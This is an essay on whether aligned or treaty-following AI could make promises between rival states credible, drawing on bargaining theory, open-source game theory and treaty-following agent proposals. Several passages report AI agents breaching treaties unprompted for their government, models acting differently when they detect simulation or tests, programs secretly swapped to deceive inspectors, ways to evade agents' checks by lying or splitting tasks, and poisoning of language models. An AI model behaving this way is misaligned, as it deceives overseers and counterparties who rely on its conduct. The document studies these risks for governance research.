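# Aligned AI as a Credible Commitment Device Between Rival States

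## Why rival states cannot trust each other's promises about AI

A commitment device is an arrangement that someone makes now so that breaking a promise later will hurt them or be impossible. For example, a borrower signs a loan contract, and the lender hands over the money because a court will enforce it. Governments have a harder time making such commitments because no court has the power to force them to comply. Some researchers have proposed that advanced AI could fill part of this gap between rival states. A government might build treaty obligations into the AI agents that work for it. Rivals might instead write the goals of one AI system together and share what it produces, or they might attach automatic consequences to a breach, so that nobody has to decide afterwards whether to punish it. Most of these proposals are untested, and some depend on technology that does not yet exist.

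Commitment problems between states are much older than AI. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one side will later have reason to break it and both know this. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for security assurances from several states, including Russia, which later violated its own. Deals about AI face a similar problem. Two leading countries might agree not to race and to split the economic gains, or a weaker country might forgo military AI in return for a stronger one's promise to leave it alone. In each case, at least one country has to keep its promise after the technology has arrived, when the balance of power may be very different from what it was at the signing.

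### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

The modern account of the problem comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). Fearon set out to explain why rational governments fight, since war destroys things and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory that yields 100 a year. A would win a war with probability 0.3, and the fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War then gives A an expected 24 a year (0.3 × 80) and B 56 (0.7 × 80). Because peace saves the 20 a year that fighting would destroy, both states do better under any peaceful split that gives A between 24 and 44 a year.

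Why would they ever miss it? Fearon found two answers that hold up for rational states. One is private information: each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a motive to exaggerate. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when the two sides know everything about each other. (He also allowed that some prizes may be impossible to divide, but thought this less convincing.)

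Fearon's simplest illustration is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, yet without a sheriff neither can convince the other that he will keep his word. The usual remedy in game theory is repetition, where a player who cheats today suffers for it later. It fails here because the first betrayal may kill the victim, who then cannot retaliate.

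The version that matters most for AI involves a shift in power. Suppose that from next year onwards, A will have a 0.9 chance of winning a war against B. A could then get 72 a year by fighting (0.9 × 80), so it will accept nothing less, leaving B with at most 28. If B fights now, it can expect 56 a year. A would like to prevent this and could even offer B the whole 100 this year. But that would not make up for B's lower income in later years unless B values next year's income at less than about 61 percent of this year's.

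B would be satisfied if it could trust A to take only 40 a year, even after A has grown strong. A would gladly promise this, because 40 is more than the 24 it could expect from a war now. But both governments know that next year A will be able to get 72, and that nothing will stop it from demanding that much. So B attacks, and both end up worse off than if A had made the promise and kept it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave the general condition. Write *d* for the share of the prize that war destroys and Δ for the rise in A's chance of winning. When both sides care enough about the future, B prefers to fight now if

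Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

In the example the left side is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the right side is 0.2, so the peace breaks down. With the same destructiveness, a rise of less than 0.25 would not meet the condition. The condition depends on the change from one period to the next, so A could rise from 0.3 to 0.9 in small yearly steps without ever giving B sufficient reason to strike. This is why Powell stressed shifts that are both large and rapid. He showed that the same mechanism underlies the gunslingers' problem, where a man who holds his fire gives the other the advantage of shooting first.

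As Fearon pointed out, B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is strong, not because it expects A to invade later. The distrust comes from the situation itself, and franker talks would not remove it, because in the model each side already understands the other's motives perfectly. Powell explained the approach of the Second World War partly in this way. British leaders grew more certain about Hitler's aims during 1939, and that certainty made them more willing to fight. Such cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they fall well short of testing it, and historians can usually find that private information also played a part.

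### How much fear is enough

AI might shift power between states further and faster than earlier technologies did. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on the others indefinitely. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assumed this was possible, because people who want the United States to race for superintelligent AI assume it too, and asked how a rival would respond. An AI that could neutralise a country's nuclear forces would remove what that country relies on for its survival. Its government might therefore attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hoping the war would stay limited. They argue that a state can race without a significant risk of great-power war only if its rivals fail to grasp what is at stake, the project stays secret,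 or the rivals think they might win the race themselves.

It is uncertain whether AI can deliver such an advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) stressed that the technical hurdles are high, above all the need to reduce the harm from a retaliatory strike to a bearable level. But they argued that a rival's fear of such an advantage could be enough to start a war.

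Suppose B would lose 100 if A dominated it and 20 if it went to war now. B's expected loss from waiting is 100 multiplied by the probability it assigns to domination. At a probability of 0.1, that loss is 10, so waiting is better. At 0.3, it is 30, so war is better. B therefore attacks once the probability passes 0.2. In general, the threshold is the loss from war divided by the loss from domination.

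The figures are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that an early war is certain to work. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping A's project, the threshold in the example would double to 0.4. The existence of a threshold still shows that an imperfect promise can work if it brings B's belief below that threshold and keeps it there.

B's belief is also the product of several probabilities. Patell and Guest observed that an adversary may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use it to crush other countries. A rival that gave each of these even odds, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the danger at one in eight and hold back without any reassurance. If it were 90 percent sure of both the possibility and the American lead, it would hold back only if it thought the chance of the United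 States using its advantage was below about one in four. A commitment device is meant for this second case, and works by lowering the rival's estimate of that chance.

### What powerful AI adds to the problem

Governments ordinarily make their promises believable by staking their reputation in public or by putting money and trade at risk. Patell and Guest named two reasons why powerful AI weakens these methods.

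One reason has been called the power-shift problem. The gain from breaking a promise may far exceed any penalty that looks serious today. If AI brings enormous economic growth, a fine that would cripple a government now may be trivial by the time it falls due. Reputation may be a weak restraint for a similar reason. Other countries punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it later, but a state that can dominate everyone may no longer need their cooperation. Its own voters may not mind a broken promise to a foreign adversary either, particularly if they benefited from it. Sacrifices made in advance to show good faith do little better. A government that secretly plans to dominate gains even more from avoiding an early war than a restrained one does, so it will make the same sacrifice and wait until it can dominate.

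The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. Models of signalling usually give each player a fixed "type", meaning hidden traits such as how much it wants to dominate others. But elections and coups replace leaders, and those who stay may come to want more as more comes within reach. Even if B were certain that today's American leaders would never abuse a decisive advantage, it would still have to ask who will hold office when the advantage arrives. If a restrained government has a 5 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, and an aggressive one never turns back, the risk is about 14 percent after three years and about 23 percent after five, which is past the threshold from the earlier example at which B prefers war.

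B may expect to catch up or find another source of security, in which case the promise has to last only until then. A commitment that holds for three years could be worth having even if nobody would trust it to last thirty.

### Why an obedient AI does not help

A state with well-behaved AI systems is not necessarily a safer neighbour, so progress in AI safety may not solve this problem by itself. Explaining why requires a few terms. An AI system's principal is the person or body whose instructions it follows. Alignment has several definitions, most of which involve making a system behave in line with stated instructions or intentions. An intent-aligned AI reliably tries to do what its principal wants, whatever that is. Developers describe the behaviour they want in a model specification, which some call a constitution, and train the system to comply, with imperfect success. Corrigibility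 is an AI's readiness to let its overseers correct, retrain or shut it down. Safety researchers value it because it allows people to repair their mistakes.

If A's government has an AI that is perfectly intent-aligned and fully corrigible, the AI will honour A's promise to take only 40 a year until the government decides it would rather have 72, and then help it get 72. Even if the developers had trained the AI to keep treaties, the government could order them to reverse that training, and a corrigible system would let them. This kind of alignment removes the danger that the AI will break the treaty on its own initiative, but it doesn't address B's worry that A's government will break it. It may make matters worse, because a government that breaks its word today needs officials and soldiers who may refuse or leak, whereas an obedient AI would carry out the order.

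In 2022, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe described a commercial version of this problem. Two leading AI developers, X and Y, consider a deal to share the profits from advanced AI if both adopt the same minimum safety measures, so that neither has to race. X expects Y to build an agent whose goal is to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could set up a second agent that quietly earns money and pays Y's shareholders directly. The money would never pass through Y's accounts, and X would struggle to recover its share even if it found out. Y's agent might also corrupt the legal process, so that even a valid claim in court would be worth little to X. Because X can foresee these risks, it probably would not sign the deal.

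O'Keefe's remedy was to make the agents themselves law-following, that is, to build them so that they obey the law even where their principal would gain from a breach. X and Y would agree to these terms:

- Every sufficiently advanced agent that either firm trains, uses, deploys or benefits from will be law-following.
- Each firm may inspect the other's agents, and the way they are developed, through a neutral third party that keeps what it learns confidential.
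- Both firms will instruct these agents to assume that the agreement binds them.
- Both will see to it that all their agents give the agreement full effect.
- In a dispute between the two, neither will use AI to its legal or strategic benefit unless the other has free and equal access to the same technology.
- Where the wording is ambiguous, the reading that places more constraints on the agents and their principals wins.

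O'Keefe thought such a contract would give each firm much more assurance than it would otherwise have, though not complete assurance. The secret cheques would stop, because an agent that respects the agreement will not send them. The weak point is the opening term, which is itself a promise about the future. Y could break it by training a lawless agent after the inspector has left. Firms can go to court if that happens. For two rival states, the same term would bring back the original problem, since each would have to trust the other to go on building agents that keep treaties.

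### The power to bind oneself

If there is a way out, it depends on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Giving up freedom can make a negotiator stronger, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a man wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that he will go no higher is useless, because the seller knows he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can check the bet, and must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

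A buyer can bind himself to drive a hard bargain, and the same method can make a promise credible. Schelling's example was a corporation's legal right to be sued, which lets it borrow because lenders need to be able to hold it to its word. States have improvised substitutes for this kind of legal enforcement. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 retrospective, Schelling recalled that ancient enemies exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. Fearon noted that a rising state can have good reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength if doing so spares it an attack.

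Schelling also described how such arrangements fail. The seller of the house could find the man who took the bet and pay him a small sum to call it off. Some promises cannot be checked, as when a politician buys a vote in a secret ballot and never learns how the voter voted. Schelling thought it useful to bargain through an agent whose instructions are very hard to change, provided the other side can see both the instructions and how hard they are to change. Treaty-following AI, which obeys its principal except where doing so would breach a designated treaty, is an attempt to build such an agent.

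The bet on the house has the three things that A's bare promise to B lacked: a rule (the $16,000 ceiling), a lock (the $5,000 that the buyer cannot get back by changing his mind), and a way for the seller to see both. A device made from AI would need the same parts: a rule about what A's systems will refuse to do, a lock that prevents A's government from removing the rule once A is strong, and a way for B to inspect both. B must be able to carry out this inspection while war is still an option for it, which in the example means this year.

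## What game theory says about promises a rival can read

Suppose A's government could show B exactly how its AI systems will decide, and B could be certain that those systems will make the decisions. Open-source game theory studies this extreme case, and takes its name from the assumption that each player can read the other's source code. Its results show what a commitment device could achieve if it were completely binding and a rival could inspect it perfectly, and how much is lost when the inspection is imperfect.

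The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has chosen. When the players are two states, A and B, with a treaty between them, cooperating means keeping it. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

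If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes this game so that each player submits a computer program to choose on its behalf. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. The paper proposes a very short program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

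When both players hand in this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If B hands in anything else, the texts differ, A's program defects, and B gets at most 1. This outcome, in which neither player can gain by switching programs, is called a program equilibrium. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in a later paper also called *Program equilibrium*, traced the idea, which is older than the name, to work by Howard in 1988. In the ordinary game B can defect while A goes on cooperating, but here B can't change its behaviour without changing its program, and A's program responds to that change.

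Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players could reach through some choice of actions, possibly random ones, as long as each player gets at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the table that minimum is 1 each, so the result covers 3 and 3, but it also covers unequal deals. If A's program defects half the time while B's always cooperates, A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B has no reason to leave this arrangement, because it would then get at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since nobody gains by cooperating with a program that always defects. Readable programs therefore make a good agreement possible, but they don't determine which agreement the players reach, or whether they reach one.

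The identical-program rule is too brittle for practical use. One extra space in B's file would make A's program defect, even though B's program would behave the same way. Rival governments would have to agree on every character of a shared program, and neither could fix a bug alone.

A's program could instead run B's program and copy whatever it does, but if B's program does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with randomness. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each layer of simulation has a 5 percent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 20 layers on average. The last layer cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on up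 to the real decision, so both programs always cooperate. A program that always defects would exploit this one in 5 percent of cases and get an average payoff of 1.2 (0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1), less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Oesterheld compared his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

Other programs look for a mathematical proof. One of them cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if they are allowed long enough proofs. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, lets both find a proof even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The program never cooperates with a defector, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program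 Equilibria*, showed that a simulating program and a proof-seeking one also form a cooperative equilibrium. This would matter to rival states, whose engineers are unlikely to settle on one design.

Small differences in the rule can still leave a state open to exploitation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled an open problem about what happens when a program that follows "defect unless there is a proof of cooperation" plays one that follows "cooperate unless there is a proof of defection". Both rules sound fair, and swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns either into the other. The paper proves from this symmetry that the two programs must choose opposite actions. The first program cannot be exploited, so it defects and gets 5, while the second cooperates and gets 0. A state that gives its rival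 the benefit of the doubt will likewise lose if the rival does not do the same.

The main attraction of simulation, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) argued in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, is that two programs that act the same are treated the same. But they found that the range of outcomes Oesterheld had shown his simulating programs could support was far narrower than the full range in Tennenholtz's theorem.

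### Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments

A conditional commitment can be something other than a computer program, such as a shop's promise to match any competitor's price. Two conditional promises can be circular, however: A will commit if B commits, and B will commit if A does. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) presents a model that avoids this circularity. It proves that in any two-player game, conditional commitments can support every possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure on its own. The commitments are voluntary, so either player can decline to make one and play the original game.

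In the earlier example of a rising state, the deal collapsed because A could not bind itself to accept 40 a year once it was strong. The theorem implies that the deal is possible again if we treat all the years as a single game and both states can make commitments this year that still hold in later years.

The theorem also covers deals that one side would resent. A could commit to a program that cooperates only if B accepts the lopsided split of 4 and 1.5, and B would then do best to accept. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) lists commitment as one of four capabilities that AI systems need to cooperate, alongside understanding other agents, communicating with them and building institutions. It also warns that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. A party that can make believable promises can also make believable threats, and committing first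 can be an advantage.

### When the rival cannot see the commitment

The classical models assume that B can read the program that will actually run, but a government could show inspectors one system and use another.

Duclaux and colleagues analyzed games in which each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the rival but does whatever the player likes. They proved that the only stable outcomes, leaving random strategies aside, are then those of the original game without programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. If A swaps a cooperative program for an indistinguishable one that defects, B's program cannot detect the change and still cooperates, so A gets 5 instead of 3. B can work this out in advance, so it disregards the program A has shown it.

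The same reasoning applies to Schelling's advice to bargain through an agent whose instructions are hard to change. If A can slip the agent a second set of instructions, B has to assume it has. Testing the agent protects B only partly. As Duclaux and colleagues noted, a player can deviate undetectably on any input outside the test set, so tests deter cheating only if the agent cannot tell them from real use.

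Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a small chance of B misreading A's commitment eliminates the advantage of committing first. To see why, suppose A first decides whether to build restrained or unrestrained AI systems. B then receives a report of A's choice that is right 99 percent of the time, and decides whether to stand down or arm. The payoffs are illustrative.

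| | B stands down | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrained** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A unrestrained** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

With a perfect report, A would choose restraint, B would stand down, and each would get 3. Suppose instead that the report is slightly unreliable and B is sure that A has chosen restraint. B will then treat any report of unrestrained systems as an error and stand down anyway, so A can build them and get 5. B therefore cannot stay sure of A's restraint, and the only stable outcome in which neither state randomizes its choice is that A builds unrestrained systems and B arms.

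Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showing that Bagwell's result depends on excluding random strategies. When players can randomize, his game always has an equilibrium close to the one under perfect observation, as long as the noise is small. In the example, A chooses restraint 99 percent of the time. B always stands down after a good report and does so about 49 percent of the time after a bad one. A bad report is then equally likely to be true or false, so B takes it seriously but doesn't always act on it. A averages 2.985, compared with 3 under perfect observation.

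Evidence from people also favours the milder view. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a signal of different quality, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studied contests in which the second mover can pay for a more precise signal, and found an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. Small errors in inspection therefore need not ruin a promise, though large rewards for cheating are harder to deal with.

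### How good the inspection has to be

A simple calculation, again only an illustration, shows the effect of the prize. Suppose honesty earns A 3. If A cheats in secret, B detects it with probability *d* and responds in time, leaving A with 1. Otherwise A gets *T*, the prize for a successful betrayal. Cheating earns A an average of *d* + (1 − *d*)*T*, so honesty pays if

*d* ≥ (*T* − 3) / (*T* − 1).

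| Prize for undetected cheating (*T*) | Detection probability needed | Largest tolerable chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 11 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 101 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 1,001 | 0.998 | 0.2% |

With the ordinary payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, an inspector who catches half of all cheats removes the gain from cheating. If the payoff for undetected cheating rises to 101, the inspector must catch 98%. A decisive strategic advantage would belong near the bottom of the table or below it. This is another form of the power-shift problem from the previous section.

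Several weak inspections can add up to a strong one. Six checks that each catch half of all cheating would together catch 98.4 percent, enough to deter cheating for a prize of 101, if they fail independently. But a government that has learned to fool one check may be able to fool the rest. A harsher penalty would also help. If a state caught cheating lost 97 instead of gaining 1, a detection probability of about 0.5 would be enough even at a prize of 101. But B would have to be able and willing to impose that penalty on a state that might already be stronger.

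Duclaux and colleagues found a transparency threshold for cooperation when they simulated eight programs playing the prisoner's dilemma with partial information about each other. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the information removed. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full information. When the programs required 80 percent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When the programs required certainty, cooperation required full transparency. The exact numbers depend on the eight programs, and the sharpness of the threshold depends on the answer to an open question about the length of proofs. The general pattern, that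 a more cautious rival needs more transparency before it cooperates, is likely to depend less on these details.

### Secrets that stand in the way of a deal

Being able to keep a promise does not help much if the two sides disagree about what to promise. Private information, Fearon's other explanation for war, can cause this disagreement. Suppose A's chance of winning is really 0.6, but B believes it is 0.3. If war is as destructive as before, A expects 48 a year from fighting, while B thinks 30 is a generous offer. A could prove its strength by revealing its plans, but B might use them to prepare a better defence.

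In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton let a player commit to reveal its private information only if the other player has made a suitable commitment of its own. A's program might open the file only after confirming that B's program will use the contents only to set a fair division. They proved a folk theorem for such games, giving conditions under which the players can reach an efficient outcome without a third-party mediator. An earlier result, *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), covered games with private information but no such disclosure. There, commitments could support only outcomes in which no player would gain by misrepresenting what it knew. Conditional disclosure could relax this limit, but only for facts that a program can verify, which might include a missile's range but probably not a leader's willingness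 to fight.

### What happens when language models play

Until recently, only theorists and hobbyists worked on programs that read each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code worked so badly that the top three entries ignored it and played at random. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now read and write programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposed using these models as approximate interpreters, which estimate what a rival's program will do when an exact proof isn't feasible.

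Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read strategic code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better, but the people who wrote these programs were not trying to fool an inspector, as a cheating government would be.

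The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They told some copies simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Each match lasted ten rounds, the copies wrote new programs for every round, and each pairing played ten matches. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents, and the honest players lost only moderate amounts to them. In a simulation where successful types spread, both honest and deceptive populations were stable. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers displaced both.

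The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the models mainly adapted to earlier rounds. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play, which doesn't help when the first betrayal is decisive.

Glass used neither repeated play nor computer code. He wrote nine strategies in plain English for a game in which one player sees the other's strategy, then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. A language model applied the strategies to all 81 pairings. The winner, with 59.1 points, shared with exactly those players that would share with it. Always sharing earned 48.1 and always taking earned 40.4. Two other models made the same decision as the first in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings. But the model applied each strategy as written, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another. The experiment shows that conditional cooperation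 does well when commitments are assumed to be visible and binding.

Models can also respond to worthless evidence. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their opponent was to them, from 0 to 100 percent, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100, with full cooperation starting between 60 and 80. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent and not at all above that. In a further test, Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. A rival could easily exploit a state whose AI cooperated because of a meaningless signal.

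*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas with several aids to cooperation, none of which involved reading the opponent's program. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 that everyone cooperates, the models scored 7 with no aid. Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised the score to 59, a trusted mediator to 70, and contracts with binding payments to 80. Contracts were the most effective aid, but rival states have nobody to enforce them.

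### From short programs to states

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long, and their readers can work out everything they will do. A modern AI system is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. B could have a complete copy of the weights and still not know how the system would act in a crisis. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner drew the same contrast between readable code and opaque weights. Duclaux and colleagues wrote that much work is still needed to connect their toy programs with large neural networks, and hoped that research into how models work internally would help. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents the cooperation of proof-seeking programs as a proof of concept.

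Simulation looks more promising than proof, since B could in principle run A's model and watch its behaviour. But B would have to reproduce the situation the model will face, including any secret instructions and data A's government might give it. The model could also behave differently if it detected the simulation.

One way around the problem is to have the neural network write a short program that makes the decision, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. B would then need to read only the program. This might suit a narrow obligation, such as releasing a payment when a sensor reports a certain value. It would not cover the many decisions in which a general-purpose AI agent could help its government evade a treaty.

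States also differ from the players in these games, who each submit a single program that makes their only move. A government has ministries, armed forces and intelligence services, and any of them might run a system the others do not know about. Glass observed that what anyone knows of an organisation's strategy comes from investigation, which can miss things. Even if B found and read every system A was running, A's next government could replace them all. The theorems exclude this by assuming that nobody can withdraw a program after submitting it.

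## Building treaty obligations into a state's own AI agents

A government could train its AI agents to consult the text of a treaty and refuse orders that would breach it. Nobody knows how to write a treaty into a neural network as readable code, but language models can read the treaty itself. In *Treaty-Following AI*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) describe this untested design in detail. They thought the agents of 2025 were too brittle and unreliable for the job, but expected more capable ones before long.

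The proposal adapts law-following AI, the idea behind O'Keefe's profit-sharing contract. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describe law-following agents as systems designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. A treaty-following agent would refuse to follow orders or use means that violate a single designated treaty.

B's main worry is that A's government will order its agents to break the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a loyal agent may also break it without any order, because it judges that a breach would help its government. They call such agents henchmen. B cannot tell whether a henchman acted on its own or on a secret order, so even a government that means to keep its word will struggle to prove it. Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite experiments in which people behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI, and in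 which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

A henchman may still consider the penalties A would face for breaching the treaty. It would then comply while A is weak and stop once A has grown too strong to punish. The agent in this proposal checks whether an action is lawful before taking it, and the action's lawfulness does not depend on A's strength.

### The treaty and the agents it covers

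The design has two components, an agent and an AI-guiding treaty. The agent is a model together with the tools and software that let it act. The treaty consists of the text the agent consults and any supporting institutions, such as a tribunal.

The text could resemble an ordinary treaty. But an agent can read a long document quickly, so negotiators could write much more detailed rules than usual, including rules for a single military base or submarine cable. They could give each side different duties, or add rules that take effect only if a particular technology appears. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that long texts are harder to agree on and can introduce new ambiguities. Governments could also sign a statement with no legal force and have their agents treat it as binding.

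The negotiators must also decide which agents to cover. If the treaty covers only the agents of A's armed forces, A can hand a forbidden task to agents in another department. If it covers every agent that A's government deploys, A can still give the task to a private contractor. The broadest option covers all agents operating from A's territory. Companies cannot sign treaties between states, so A would have to pass a law that allows them to deploy only treaty-following agents. The treaty could also hold A responsible for whatever any agent on its territory does, or require A to run separate agents that police the private ones.

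Maas and Olasunkanmi mostly analyse the narrowest case, in which the treaty covers only agents that a state deploys in specific fields. That is a sensible place to start on the legal questions, but it would do little to reassure a distrustful rival, because the state could still do what the treaty forbids by using a single agent outside the treaty that has the right skills.

### How an agent would reach a decision

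Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a chain of thought. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest building the legal check into this reasoning. Before accepting a goal or taking a step towards it, the agent would do the following:

1. Look for any issue that the goal, or the planned route to it, raises under the treaty.
2. Find the provision that the action might breach and work out the plausible readings of it.
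3. If the text leaves doubt, consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty, and rank the readings.
4. Estimate how likely the action is to be a breach, and compare this with the level of risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
5. Refuse if the risk is too high, and perhaps suggest another way to reach the goal. Otherwise, go ahead.

Suppose A and B have agreed that neither will use AI agents to "intrude, or prepare to intrude" into the control systems of the other's electricity grid. They have set the acceptable risk of a breach at 5 percent. A's intelligence service tells an agent to map the network of a power company in B and list every device an outsider could reach.

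Mapping the network is not an attack, so the goal is not plainly illegal. But the network is on the treaty's protected list, and mapping it might fall under the words "prepare to intrude". Preparation could begin only when someone steals a password or plants software, or it could include any reconnaissance. The preamble favours the broader reading because it gives the treaty's purpose as preventing surprise attacks on the grid. The agent estimates a 70 percent chance that the mapping would breach the treaty.

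The agent then finds a ruling by the treaty's tribunal that probing another state's devices counts as preparation, while reading public documents does not. Its estimate rises to 95 percent for scanning the network, but is 2 percent for a report based on company filings and published maps. It refuses the scan and offers to write the report.

A government that still wanted the map could tell the agent that the power company had asked for a security test, and the agent might have no way to check. It could also divide the work, asking one agent for a list of addresses, another for the makes of the devices and a third for known flaws in those makes. Maas and Olasunkanmi foresee this problem in teams of agents, where each may find its own part lawful and blame any breach on the others. Agents could ask what their work is for, but this helps only if they get a truthful answer.

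Because the risk limit applies to each action separately, breaches can still add up. An agent that took 1,000 actions, each with a 5 percent chance of being a breach, would commit about 50 breaches without exceeding its limit. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect an agent to make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. A treaty would therefore need a much lower limit for serious acts or a cap on total risk, and either would make agents refuse more harmless work.

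Legal research also uses computing power, and fully researching every action beforehand would make the agents too expensive. They could reduce the work by investigating only when an action's legality looks doubtful, looking up how other agents decided similar cases, or asking a specialised legal agent.

### Who settles what the treaty means

In the example, a tribunal had already ruled on the disputed words. Without such a ruling, the agent would use the rules of interpretation in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. These rules apply to all states as customary international law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The United States has not ratified the Convention, but the State Department has described it as a statement of existing law.

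Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and any other relevant rules of international law that apply between them. If the meaning is still obscure, or the result is absurd, the interpreter may turn to the records of the negotiations. The Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi conclude that an AI agent may use these rules to govern its own conduct, although its reading would not bind anyone else.

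The rules could be hard to follow in practice. Negotiating records are often scattered or closed to the public, and an agent could search for other relevant rules almost without end. Someone might also plant false evidence of how states have applied the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 percent of the time. B could use the same method to persuade A's agents that every state already accepts B's reading of a clause. One defence is to have agents rely only on records that the parties have authenticated.

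Even with identical evidence, the two states' agents might read the same clause differently. Unlike a neutral judge, who looks for the best reading, a government's own lawyer often looks for the most favourable one that is still defensible. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that gave their interests no weight. If A's agents read "prepare to intrude" narrowly and mapped B's grid, while B's agents read it broadly and left A's grid alone, B would believe A had breached the treaty and A would believe it had complied.

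Training can produce the same bias by accident, because models tend to tell users what they want to hear. Differences in language and legal tradition could widen the gap, since each side's agents might work from the treaty in their own language or from the domestic law that implements it.

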